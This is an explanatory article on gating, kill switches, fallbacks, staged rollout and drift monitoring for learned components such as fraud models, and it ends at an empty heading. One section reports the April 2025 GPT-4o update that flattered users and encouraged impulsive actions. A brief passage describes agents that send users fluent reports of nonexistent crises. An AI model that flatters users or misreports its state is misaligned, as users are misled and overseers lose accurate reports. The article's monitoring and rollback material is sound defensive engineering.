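# Runtime gating, kill switches and graceful degradation for learned components in decision pipelines

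## What are gates, kill switches and fallbacks, and why do learned components need them?

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. Examples include fraud scores at banks, bot detectors on websites, driving policies and language-model agents. Each sits on a decision path, the steps from an input to an action such as declining a payment or braking a car. A gate is a check on that path that determines whether the component, or one of its outputs, may affect the action. When a gate takes the component out, a fallback must act in its place. The fallback may be a rule, an older model, a simpler controller, a person or a safe stop. A kill switch is a control that lets an authorised person or program stop the component at once, whatever state it is in. Graceful degradation means that the system continues to work at a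 reduced but acceptable level after losing a part.

Gates, kill switches and fallbacks are older than machine learning. An industrial interlock cuts the power to a press when somebody opens its guard. Control engineers have long kept a simple backup controller beside a complicated one, and the Simplex architecture turned this practice into a formal method. In software, a circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service after a run of errors and tries again after a pause. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes. All of these devices react to something that can be measured as it happens, such as an open guard, a timeout or a price.

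Sometimes a learned component offers the same convenience. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, worked with LinnOS, which uses a learned model to predict whether a solid-state disk will answer a request quickly or slowly. A wrong "quickly" sends the request to a slow disk. They added a check that runs once a second and compares the rate of such mistakes with a limit of 5%. Above the limit, the check sets a single variable that disables the model, and the system returns to its default behaviour. In their demonstration the average delay fell after the switch. The measured condition, a rate above 5%, is the trigger; the event of taking the model out is a trip; the default behaviour is the fallback. (Saxena and colleagues themselves call the condition a "rule" and keep "trigger" for the timer that starts each check.)

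The guardrail takes about a dozen lines of code, and it works because it is clear almost immediately whether the disk was slow. A bank that scores payments for fraud can't check its scores that quickly.

### One payment, from request to feedback

In this example, a bank runs a fraud model on 1,000,000 card payments a day. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, puts card fraud across the EU and the wider European Economic Area in 2024 at €1.3 billion, or 0.033% of the value of card payments. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) gives a rate of about 0.01% by number of payments in Cyprus, where the rate by value was a little under half the European one. Scaling that rate up to the European level gives roughly 0.02%, or 200 frauds a day, which is reasonable only as a working figure.

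At 14:02 a customer pays €180 for headphones in a web shop. The first checks involve no learning. They test whether the card is active, whether the account holds enough money and whether there have been too many attempts. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a real system in which these checks take a few milliseconds and hand-written rules then block the most obvious frauds. Software then adds facts about the cardholder, such as average weekly spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchase.

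An input gate belongs just before the model. It checks whether the fields are present and whether their values resemble those in the training data. A payment that fails may be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything the bank trained the model on, and the gate can send it straight to the fallback.

The model returns a score of 0.03, an estimated 3% chance of fraud. An output gate checks that the score arrived in time and lies between 0 and 1, then applies any rules that take precedence over it. *Transaction risk prevention*, from the payment company Stripe, explains that such rules can allow a payment, block it, send it for review or request 3D Secure, an extra authentication step. One example in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* allows every payment from the merchant's own call centre, and another sends prepaid-card payments above $1,000 to review. No rule applies to the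 headphones purchase, the score is low, and the bank approves the payment.

At some banks the model scores payments after authorisation, as in the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, where a high score alerts an investigator. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* calls this stage "near real-time". It is too late to stop the current payment, but the bank can still block the card before the next one. The model can be unavailable for ten minutes at this stage without any customer noticing. In the running example the score comes before approval, so the bank needs an answer within milliseconds, from the model or from something else.

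The kill switch acts between score and action. In the simplest design, it is a setting that the output gate reads for every payment. Once an operator flips it, the gate ignores the score and the fallback decides. The bank's fallback might be a short list of hand-written rules, such as one that gives a high fraud score to any payment made on a different continent less than an hour after the previous one. Flipping the switch does not affect the headphones payment, which the bank has already approved. That payment is an in-flight action, issued but not yet complete, and it needs separate handling. The switch also fails if a forgotten batch job reads the same scores and declines payments by another route. Engineers call it complete mediation when every route to an action passes through the gate.

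Payment networks have run fallbacks of this kind for years. When a customer's bank cannot respond, Visa "stands in" and approves or declines the payment according to pre-defined rules. A newer version adds deep learning on each cardholder's past transactions, which makes the fallback a learned component too. Visa claims that this version matches the banks' approval decisions with up to 95% accuracy. If 95% held for all of the example's traffic, a day on the fallback would still produce 50,000 decisions that differ from the bank's.

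### Why ordinary error handling is not enough

Programmers already have exceptions, timeouts, health checks and alarms, which work well against failures that anyone can see. One such obvious failure was a software bug that delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase on Monday 16 November 2026. Some customers got an error message, and by 2 pm nearly 4,800 users had reported problems to a tracking site, according to Hindustan Times' *US bank outages hit Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo*. IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* reports that transactions were posting normally again by about 6.30 pm.

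Suppose another team at the example bank changes the amount field from cents to euros and forgets to tell the people who run the fraud model. The model now treats a €180 payment as €1.80. It still returns a score between 0 and 1 on time, but the score is probably low because tiny payments look harmless. No exception occurs, and the service's error rate stays at zero while the bank approves most of the day's 200 frauds.

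Silent failure, meaning wrong predictions with no error or warning, was the most common answer in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), a survey that asked participants for their top five production challenges. Nineteen participants chose it, and only six chose exception handling. An engineer quoted in the interview study *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) complained that machine-learning bugs slip past tests and "just silently cause errors". Another bug in that study was a swap of two variables in the training code. Training accuracy stayed high, and a colleague found the swap only by reading the code.

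Language-model agents have their own version of this problem, which *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) calls "fail-plausible", in which the agent sends its user a fluent report of a crisis that does not exist. The paper analyses eight weeks of failures in one such system. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from recurring. That percentage may not carry over to other systems.

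Conventional software also produces wrong numbers without any visible error. The longest-lived failures in that same agent system occurred in the connections between simple parts that each worked correctly. Learned components can also fail visibly, as Cloudflare's bot detector did in November 2025. The important difference seems to be what a checker can compare the output with. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out what it should have returned for the headphones, but nobody can do this for a score of 0.03. The only real test is whether the payment turns out to be fraudulent, and that takes time.

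How soon the bank learns of a fraud depends on the cardholder. Online merchants usually learn of one through a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank returns the money. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) points out that the cardholder must first notice the theft and then file a dispute. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that in a working system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of their first fraud and 30% within a day; a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. If each of the example's 200 daily frauds hits a different card, the bank learns of about 2 within an hour and 60 within a day.

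Confirming that a payment was honest takes even longer, because the only evidence is that nobody disputes it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe banks treating payments as genuine if they remain undisputed for a set period, such as a month. A bank may never learn whether a declined payment was honest, and a fraud model that wrongly declines thousands of good customers generates no chargebacks for those payments. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this as a form of censoring, because the model's own rejections remove cases from the record that could be used to judge it.

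The quickest labels also depend on the model, because they come from investigators who phone the cardholders behind its alerts. A model that has stopped detecting fraud raises few useful alerts, so the bank gets few fast labels just when it needs them. The delays above were measured on a system with working detection and would probably be longer with a broken model.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its outcome the blind period, and tested which changes a monitor can detect during it. Using about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset, he introduced artificial changes and ran checks that needed no outcomes. The checks caught every change that altered the inputs. They missed the case in which payments looked the same as before but different ones were fraudulent. No better check on the same data would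 have helped, because the model's inputs, and therefore its scores, had not changed. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to create this case by making stolen-card payments look like ordinary shopping.

### Fail open, fail closed, fail stale

The system needs a policy for the errors it does detect. Suppose the fraud model stops responding for an hour. If payments arrive at an even rate, about 41,700 will come in during that hour, and around 8 of them will be fraudulent.

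Failing open means letting the action through unchecked. The bank approves all 41,700 payments and loses the money on 8 of them. The loss stays that low only while fraudsters don't know that the bank fails open. If a malformed request can make the model time out, somebody will learn to send malformed requests, and the estimate of 8 an hour will no longer hold.

Failing closed means blocking the action. The bank declines everything, which stops the 8 frauds but also turns away more than 41,000 honest customers, some of them at a pharmacy counter.

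A system fails stale when it keeps using the last version known to work. If last night's retraining produced a corrupt file, the bank keeps yesterday's model, which is likely to be nearly as good. The same policy is far more dangerous for the list of blocked cards, because a card reported stolen at 10:00 still counts as valid at 10:05. A bank can also run on an old model for six weeks without anyone remembering that it was meant to be temporary.

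In an incident at PayPal in August 2025, one system failed open and others then failed closed. PayPal's fraud filter failed and unchecked direct debits went out to banks alongside legitimate ones, according to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, as cited in the BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*. The effect was to fail open, whether or not PayPal's engineers had intended it. German banks then failed closed, stopping legitimate payments along with the bad ones. The newspaper put the blocked sum at around €10 billion, while a banking source quoted in Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* put it somewhere between hundreds of millions and billions. Online merchants got their money late, as TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* describes. It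 is unclear from these reports whether the filter was a learned model, but the sequence would be the same either way.

Limits can make a policy much safer. Since 1 July 2026, a Swedish scheme set out in the Riksbank's *Offline payments* has let people pay by card for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel during a communications failure of up to seven days. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the chip authorises the purchase up to a certain amount. The terminal stores the payment and sends it on when the connection returns. The scheme fails open but caps the possible loss in advance, which seems clearly better than the alternatives for groceries but would be reckless for a €9,000 transfer to a new recipient. The right policy depends on the payment, so one bank may reasonably use all three.

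Good backup systems reduce how often the choice arises. When a technical fault halted some payments at the British bank Monzo in August 2024, the bank moved customers to a backup that could process 99.9% of payments, according to a source in Bank Automation News' *Monzo moves clients to backup after outage* (2024). But error policies and backups both need an error to trigger them, and the model that reads euros as cents doesn't raise one.

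### Three timescales of control

The kill switch is a manual emergency stop that works in minutes. It is for problems that no trigger measures, such as when a call-centre supervisor notices forty complaints about declined cards, or an engineer reads an output and finds it absurd. In the agent system described in *When Errors Become Narratives*, the best detector was a human reading the system's output. With a kill switch, people who notice such a problem can stop the component without waiting for a diagnosis.

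Automatic removal during use can be faster if the evidence arrives quickly. The LinnOS check runs every second because mistakes show up immediately. A fraud model's trigger can react within seconds to missing fields or strange scores, but a trigger that counts confirmed frauds has to wait days for its data. Automatic removal can also happen without good cause, which needlessly puts a million payments a day on the weaker fallback. Designers often add hysteresis, a stricter condition for readmission than for removal, so that the system does not switch back and forth.

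Admission before use is the slowest of the controls and the only one that can catch a bad model before it affects a customer. It involves several separate decisions. In robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a newly trained model needs validation before release, and that releasing it does not by itself activate it on any robot. A bank can likewise approve and install a new fraud model, then have it score live payments for a month without affecting them, so that chargebacks have time to arrive.

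## How is a learned component admitted to a live decision path?

A new fraud model usually goes through an offline test on old data, then shadow mode, then a staged rollout, before it decides on every payment. In shadow mode, the model runs on live inputs, and the bank records its outputs without acting on them. In a staged rollout, the bank gives the model a small share of live traffic, often called a canary, and increases that share only while measured health stays good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to controllers that learn by trial and error, adds simulator stress tests before shadow mode and advises against full deployment until the team has tested its monitoring and rollback.

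### What each stage can reveal

For the offline test, the bank might train the candidate on payments up to June and test it on July's payments once the chargebacks have arrived. The bank can easily repeat this test and add rare cases by hand. But payments that the old model declined in July have no outcome, so the bank can't use them to evaluate the candidate. The test also uses clean stored data, whereas the live system computes the same fields with different software in a few milliseconds.

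*Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a detector of unusual ship movements, includes a drill in which the candidate had a bug in the code that prepares live inputs. The candidate got a perfect score on the offline test because the drill's designers had built the test data to produce one. The shadow comparison then found an average score difference of 0.61, above the limit of 0.05, and stopped the candidate. Everything in the drill was synthetic, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often such bugs occur.

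Shadow mode also exposes the candidate to real load. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a fixed offline batch does not test a model on the batch sizes and prompt lengths of live traffic. In the running example, the candidate scores all 1,000,000 payments each day, including the roughly 200 frauds. If it would have declined a payment that the old model approved, the bank eventually learns which model was right. Payments that only the old model declines still have no outcome.

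Shadow mode cannot show how people or other systems react to the component's actions, because its decisions are only logged. A customer whose card is declined may try again, use another card or phone the bank. A fraudster may try smaller amounts until one goes through. This limitation is more serious for a driving policy, since each action changes the next input. If the policy would have braked a second before the car did, the images it receives during that second still come from a car that hasn't braked.

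A staged rollout does show reactions. The bank could assign 1% of its cards to the candidate at random. It should split by card instead of by payment, because otherwise a customer's retry may go to a different model than the first attempt. If those cards are typical, the candidate decides on 10,000 payments a day. If the old model declines 1% of payments, a candidate that declines twice as many produces about 200 declines a day instead of the expected 100, and somebody should notice within hours.

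Missed fraud is much harder to detect at this stage. The 1% group contains about 2 frauds a day, so collecting 100 takes about 50 days, compared with half a day in shadow mode. A small canary works well for finding crashes, delays and customer complaints, but it is nearly useless for measuring whether the model detects fraud.

The old model has to keep running on the other cards during the rollout. December's fraud differs from November's, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the new model's effect from the change in fraud. Even a side-by-side comparison has limits when the data are changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that the change that prompted the retraining may also have corrupted the new version. For example, a bank that retrains a few days into a new kind of attack will label many of the frauds as honest payments, because the victims haven't complained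 yet.

Some faults are too rare to show up until the new version handles all the traffic. In a system that processes about a million payments a day, a fault that affects one payment in a million appears about once a day at full traffic, but once in 100 days on 1% of it. The old version should therefore stay ready for a while after full rollout. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a "blue-green" arrangement, in which a team keeps two identical production environments, one serving and one idle, and returns to the old model by switching between them.

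### The promotion test as a statistical decision

Suppose a component must succeed in at least 85 of 100 trials before it can move to the next stage. One that truly succeeds 88% of the time deserves to pass. On average it fails 12 trials, but luck moves that number up and down with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 3.2. If the trials are independent, the chance that it falls short is

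P(at most 84 successes) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.88ᵏ × 0.12¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 84, ≈ 0.14.

The test rejects this good component about one time in seven. It also has about a one-in-eight chance of admitting a component that succeeds only 80% of the time, which we would want to keep out.

| Trials | Successes needed | Rejects the 88% component | Admits the 80% component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 14% | 13% |
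| 100 | 82 | 3% | 36% |
| 400 | 340 | 3% | 0.6% |

Lowering the pass mark to 82 makes the good component more likely to pass, but also admits far more bad ones. Only more trials reduce both the rejection of good components and the admission of bad ones. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the random spread in the measured success rate, from 3.2 percentage points to 1.6. A component whose true success rate is exactly 85% will still pass roughly half the time, however long the test.

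Repeated attempts make the test easier to pass by chance. If a team retrains its 80% component without improving it and submits it five times, each time on fresh trials, the component has about an even chance of passing at least once. The gate should therefore account for the number of attempts as well as the results.

The pass mark is often the current model's measured performance, which is also noisy. If two components both succeed 88% of the time and each gets 100 separate trials, the difference between their measured rates has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. Running both on the same inputs, as shadow mode does, usually removes much of this noise, because only cases where one succeeds and the other fails affect the difference.

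*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such a gate using a simulated two-armed robot that inserts a peg into a hole and whose skills the researchers kept retraining. After each round, the gate ran the candidate and the current version for 30 fresh episodes each. It promoted the candidate if its average reward, a score for how well an episode went, was no more than 10% below the current version's. In three of the 13 rounds, the researchers replaced the candidate with a copy that had random noise added to its parameters.

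Over four runs, the gate blocked all 12 damaged candidates. This was close to guaranteed, because the damage reduced the reward by 16% to 36% and the limit was 10%. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the clean candidates, which is more informative. That rate was zero in two runs and 40% and 50% in the others, so the average is a poor guide to any single run. The clean candidates had no added noise, but ordinary retraining can also make a skill worse, so some of the rejections were probably correct.

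The same study tried promoting every candidate and reverting when the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. This caught 9 of the 12 damaged versions with no false alarms. The three misses all came in one run, where the reward drops of 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4% were within the limit. Because reverting happens only after a damaged version is in use, it seems better as a backup to a promotion gate than as a replacement for one.

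A promotion test must measure useful work as well as harm. A fraud model that declined every payment would do well on a test that counted only missed fraud. Qin and colleagues also built a filter that screened the robot's actions, and judged it by the number of safety violations it removed. On five of six tasks it removed at least 98% of them, mainly by replacing the robot's action with no movement on 75% to 100% of steps. The robot completed no task while the filter was on, though without the filter it had succeeded on only one task, in 2% of episodes.

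### What happens when a stage is missing

In a companion study, *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) examine how much each stage of a seven-stage process contributes. They put new versions of robot skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects through registration, a compatibility check, tests in an isolated simulation (a sandbox), shadow mode, activation, monitoring and, if necessary, rollback. A robot arm cannot give 1% of its traffic to a new version, because only one version can control the arm at a time. The shadow version therefore ran in a parallel simulator.

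The sandbox produced 60% of the detections in these two testing stages, and shadow mode produced the rest. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only under the timing of the shadow runs. But the "live" shadow runs were simulated, and the researchers designed the faults around the properties their process checks.

They then estimated the effect of removing stages one at a time:

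| Process | Faulty upgrades caught | Activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.0% | 0.0% | Measured |
| Without sandbox | 58.3% | 12.5% | Recomputed from logs |
| Without shadow mode | 66.7% | 6.2% | Recomputed from logs |
| Without monitoring | 62.5% | 10.4% | Recomputed from logs |
| Without rollback | 75.0% | 8.3% | Recomputed from logs |
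| Immediate replacement | 0.0% | 40.0% | Measured |

The middle rows are less trustworthy than the first and last. Qin and colleagues calculated them by switching off a stage in the decision logic and replaying logs from the complete process, which cannot capture how removing the stage would have changed later behaviour. They report that fresh runs of two variants, one without shadow mode and one without monitoring, agreed with the recalculated results to within 2 percentage points, but elsewhere they list independent runs of these variants as future work. They also describe the loss of monitoring as the most damaging, although their figures are worse without the sandbox than without monitoring on five of six measures.

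The order of importance is therefore unsettled, but it seems clear that catching a bad upgrade is of limited use without a way to reverse it. Without rollback, the process caught as many faulty upgrades as before, but the share of successful recoveries fell from 79.6% to 4.2%.

### Feature files, thresholds and prompts

The bank can change its fraud decisions without changing the model. It might lower the score at which it declines a payment from 0.9 to 0.8, replace the file that defines the model's input fields, or edit the prompt if the model reads text. These changes can do as much damage as a new model, and they often reach every server within seconds because people think of them as settings.

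Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in late 2025, one involving a data file for its bot detector and the other a control flag. After these outages, it announced Snapstone in 2026, an internal system that packages a configuration change and releases it gradually. Snapstone monitors network health as the change spreads and automatically reverses it if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for any unit of configuration they define, including a data file or a single flag. Teams could already stage configuration releases before Snapstone, but each had to build much of the process itself, and many changes went out without staging.

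For some services, the company also releases changes by customer group, starting with free customers. Cloudflare says that a repeat of the faulty bot-detector file would now affect no more than a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible for a fault that crashes software. But free customers may use the service differently from large businesses, so a first stage without problems is weaker evidence that a change is safe than a random sample would be. Health monitoring also has to measure something that the fault changes. If the bank released its faulty switch from cents to euros in stages and monitored only the error rate, every stage would look healthy.

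A rollback also has to restore all the parts together. If the bank restores last month's fraud model but leaves the new input file in place, the old model will treat amounts in euros as cents. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore treats the whole configuration as the unit of rollback, including the model, the feature definitions and the transformations it depends on.

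### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release, even though the update had gone through several of these stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it.

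Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, and none of the pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce this behaviour quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults.

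The two days of close monitoring came after the rollout had finished, too late to limit how many people were affected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped either. The company's A/B tests use thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, and training had just begun to reward the same ratings. A larger sample would have reduced random error, but the test would still have favored the faulty behavior.

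OpenAI has since said that behaviour problems can block a launch, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It also added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations.

In 2026 OpenAI described a method for testing language models that closely resembles shadow mode. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the candidate write a new one and measures how often the new replies contain unwanted behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw any data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted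 the direction correctly 92% of the time.

Replaying old conversations might well have exposed the flattery in GPT-4o before launch, if someone had checked for it. But replay can't show how users would respond to the new replies, or how their use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI blamed the failure on paying too little attention to those changes over time and giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

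## Which signals should take a model out of use, and where should the threshold lie?

A fraud model that passed every admission test in March may be unfit for use by May, because fraudsters have changed their methods or another team has changed an input field. The trigger for removing it has to use something the bank can measure: the model's inputs, its outputs or the effects of its decisions. Saxena and colleagues, whose LinnOS check disables a model when its mistake rate passes 5%, list six properties worth checking and sort them into these three groups. Their examples concern memory, caches and processor time, but each property has a counterpart at the bank.

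| Property | Observes | A check at the bank | Earliest warning | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution inputs | Inputs | Amounts and countries are spread as in the training data | Before the decision | Fraud that looks like ordinary shopping |
| Robustness | Outputs | A one-cent change in the amount barely moves the score | At the decision | Scores that are steadily wrong |
| Legal bounds | Outputs | The score lies between 0 and 1 | At the decision | Every wrong score within the bounds |
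| Decision quality | Effects | The model catches more fraud than the hand-written rules | Days to weeks | Honest customers whom the model declined |
| Decision overhead | Effects | The model saves more than its delay and computing cost | Seconds for delay, weeks for savings | Wrong answers that arrive quickly |
| Fairness and liveness | Effects | No payment waits indefinitely, and the model declines no group of customers far more often than the rest | Seconds to days | Harm spread evenly over everyone |

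Input checks give the earliest warning, but a range check on single payments would miss the switch from cents to euros, because a €180 payment misread as €1.80 is still a valid amount. A check on the median of the last 100 payments would catch it, because the median would fall to a hundredth of its usual value. At a million payments a day, the bank receives 100 payments in about nine seconds.

Input checks don't measure whether the model's answers are still right. Amounts, shops and shopping hours all change at Christmas, yet the model may still work well. The answers can also go wrong when the inputs haven't changed, as in the case that Solozobov's checks missed, where only the fraud changed. Saxena and colleagues therefore suggest only reporting input drift, and replacing the model for more serious violations such as illegal outputs.

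Output checks come a few milliseconds later. The bounds check adds almost no overhead, but it catches almost no errors. The bank can also monitor the outputs as a group. If the model normally declines 1% of payments and has declined only 0.2% over the past hour, something has probably changed. Two other output signals, not among the six properties, are the model's confidence and the disagreement among several models given the same input.

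Only the effects of a model's decisions show whether it is doing its job, and a bank learns most of them late. It can get partial evidence of wrongly declined payments within minutes. If many customers retry a declined payment and then pass 3D Secure authentication, the model is probably declining honest people. The bank has no similarly early sign of missed fraud. SOL, a framework for learned agents on cloud servers, combines checks on inputs, outputs and performance, which makes sense because the others usually catch what one misses.

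### Three signals compared on video streaming

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three signals on video streaming, a task with a good simple fallback. A video player downloads a film in pieces of about four seconds and chooses a picture quality for each. If the quality is too high for the connection, the film stops while the next piece loads. The learned component was Pensieve, a neural network trained by trial and error. The fallback, Buffer-Based, is a rule that picks the quality according to how much video the player has already stored.

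Each session earned a score:

score = Σ Rₙ − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|

Here Rₙ is the bitrate of piece n, Tₙ is the time the viewer spent waiting for it, and μ sets the penalty for waiting. The last sum penalises jumps in quality.

One signal was the novelty of the input. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data, classified recent download speeds as inside or outside that boundary. After three "outside" results in a row, the player switched to the fallback. Another signal was disagreement about the action. Rotman and colleagues trained five copies of Pensieve from different random starting points and measured how much their choices differed. The third signal was disagreement about value, measured across five networks that estimated how well the rest of the session would go. For both kinds of disagreement, Rotman and colleagues discarded the two outputs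 furthest from the average to reduce noise, and required the signal to stay above its limit for a set number of steps before the player switched.

The experiment used six sets of network conditions, two from real mobile networks (3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium) and four artificial. Training on each set and testing on all six gives 6 matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. To compare the signals fairly, the limits for disagreement were adjusted until all three guarded players scored the same on the network conditions they were trained for.

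On the matched pairs, Pensieve alone did best, followed by the guarded versions and then the fallback, a simple rule. The gap between guarded and unguarded Pensieve is the performance lost to false trips. On the mismatched pairs, the fallback usually beat Pensieve, which in some cases did worse than a player that chose video quality at random.

All three signals improved on unguarded Pensieve in the worst case, the mean and the median. Novelty detection had the best worst case and the best mean, while disagreement about value had the best single result. Disagreement about the action had a slightly better median than the others, but a much lower worst case and a mean below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good ways of choosing. They would then disagree even on familiar networks, and the limit had to be set so loosely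 that it missed real trouble.

Novelty detection was also the fastest to train and run. Training took under eight seconds, against about eight hours for each copy of Pensieve and four for each value network. Each check took 0.5 milliseconds, compared with 3 or 4 for the ensembles. A video player that decides every few seconds has time for any of these checks, but a bank that has to answer within milliseconds might not.

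The experiment used one learned policy, one fallback and one video, and Rotman and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The simple rule was also better on most of the mismatched pairs, so those pairs favour any signal that trips readily. A trigger that always tripped would have done very well there and poorly only on the matched pairs. At a bank whose fallback is a short list of rules, the model may still handle unfamiliar payments better, and a trigger that trips readily would then do harm.

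### How well do novelty and confidence predict errors?

Work on image and text classifiers gives less reason to trust such signals on single inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image models with scores based on the model's confidence. At the threshold where 95% of familiar images passed, an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed.

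The paper's explanation is that confidence measures how sure the model is about which of its known labels to choose, not whether any of them applies. A classifier for cats and dogs can be very confident about an aeroplane if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. It can also be unsure about a familiar picture. In one of its tests, the paper used confidence to separate truly unfamiliar images from ordinary test images that showed several objects and so had more than one correct label. Confidence scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

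Measuring an input's distance from the training data in the network's internal representation has a related problem, because the network learns only the distinctions its training task requires. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The distance score achieved 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, barely better than chance.

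More training data and larger models help less than expected in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Members of an ensemble agree more closely as their training data grow, so their disagreement becomes a weaker sign that an input is unfamiliar. A bank that trains an ensemble on years of payment records faces this problem. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images, the largest model tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5% that no score based on its internal features could remove.

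These results measure how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs, but a gate needs to detect inputs the model is likely to get wrong. In one language test, BART, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right on 96.3% of familiar examples. At the same 95% setting, more than 95% of the examples from another collection, SNLI, were let through. But SNLI has the same kind of question and the same possible answers, so BART may well have got many of them right, and taking it out of use for those would have been a false trip.

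*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a gate handles misclassifications and outliers together. The ideal gate accepts familiar inputs that the model classifies correctly and rejects everything else, including familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. The paper scores gates by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that are both accepted and classified correctly. In one set of tests on small photographs, confidence alone scored 67.4 when the outliers resembled the training images and 57.0 when they were very different. Adding the best novelty score raised these figures to 67.7 and 59.2. It therefore barely helped with similar outliers, which are the kind a fraudster would try to produce.

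The 2026 study also shows that thresholds chosen on one kind of outlier can work poorly on another. The researchers chose limits for confidence and novelty using one set of outliers, then tested them on handwritten digits. The F1 score was 26.0, compared with 31.9 for the limits that worked best on the digits. The best confidence limit was 0.927 for the original outliers but 0.371 for the digits. In practice, the best limits can't be known in advance, since a bank, for example, can't tune its limits on next year's fraud. Even with the limits chosen on the original outliers, using both signals still beat using either one alone (24.4 and 24.9).

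Signals work better on groups of inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M, which draws many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and records the largest share of inputs on which any version disagrees with the model itself. If this share is higher than about 90% of the values seen on familiar data, D3M raises an alarm. The researchers tried it on three changes known to reduce accuracy. With 50 unlabelled inputs, the detection rates were as follows:

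| Method | Heart-disease records from other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Classifier that tries to tell old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement test | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The model did worse on the new photographs, but they looked so much like the old ones that both input comparisons raised alarms less often than the 10% false-alarm rate the researchers had allowed. The methods based on several models or versions mostly detected the problem, but D3M was erratic with few inputs. On the heart-disease records, its detection rate was 38% with 10 records and 25% with 20, and it varied widely between runs.

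Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days of admission. Its accuracy barely fell on records from later years, and D3M raised few alarms on them, fewer than the methods it was compared with. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages, accuracy clearly dropped and every method raised alarms.

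Disagreement worked well as a signal here but badly in the streaming experiment. A plausible reason is that there are many good ways to stream a film but only one correct label for a photograph, so disagreement between competent streaming policies is much weaker evidence of a fault.

### When is one decision worth a review?

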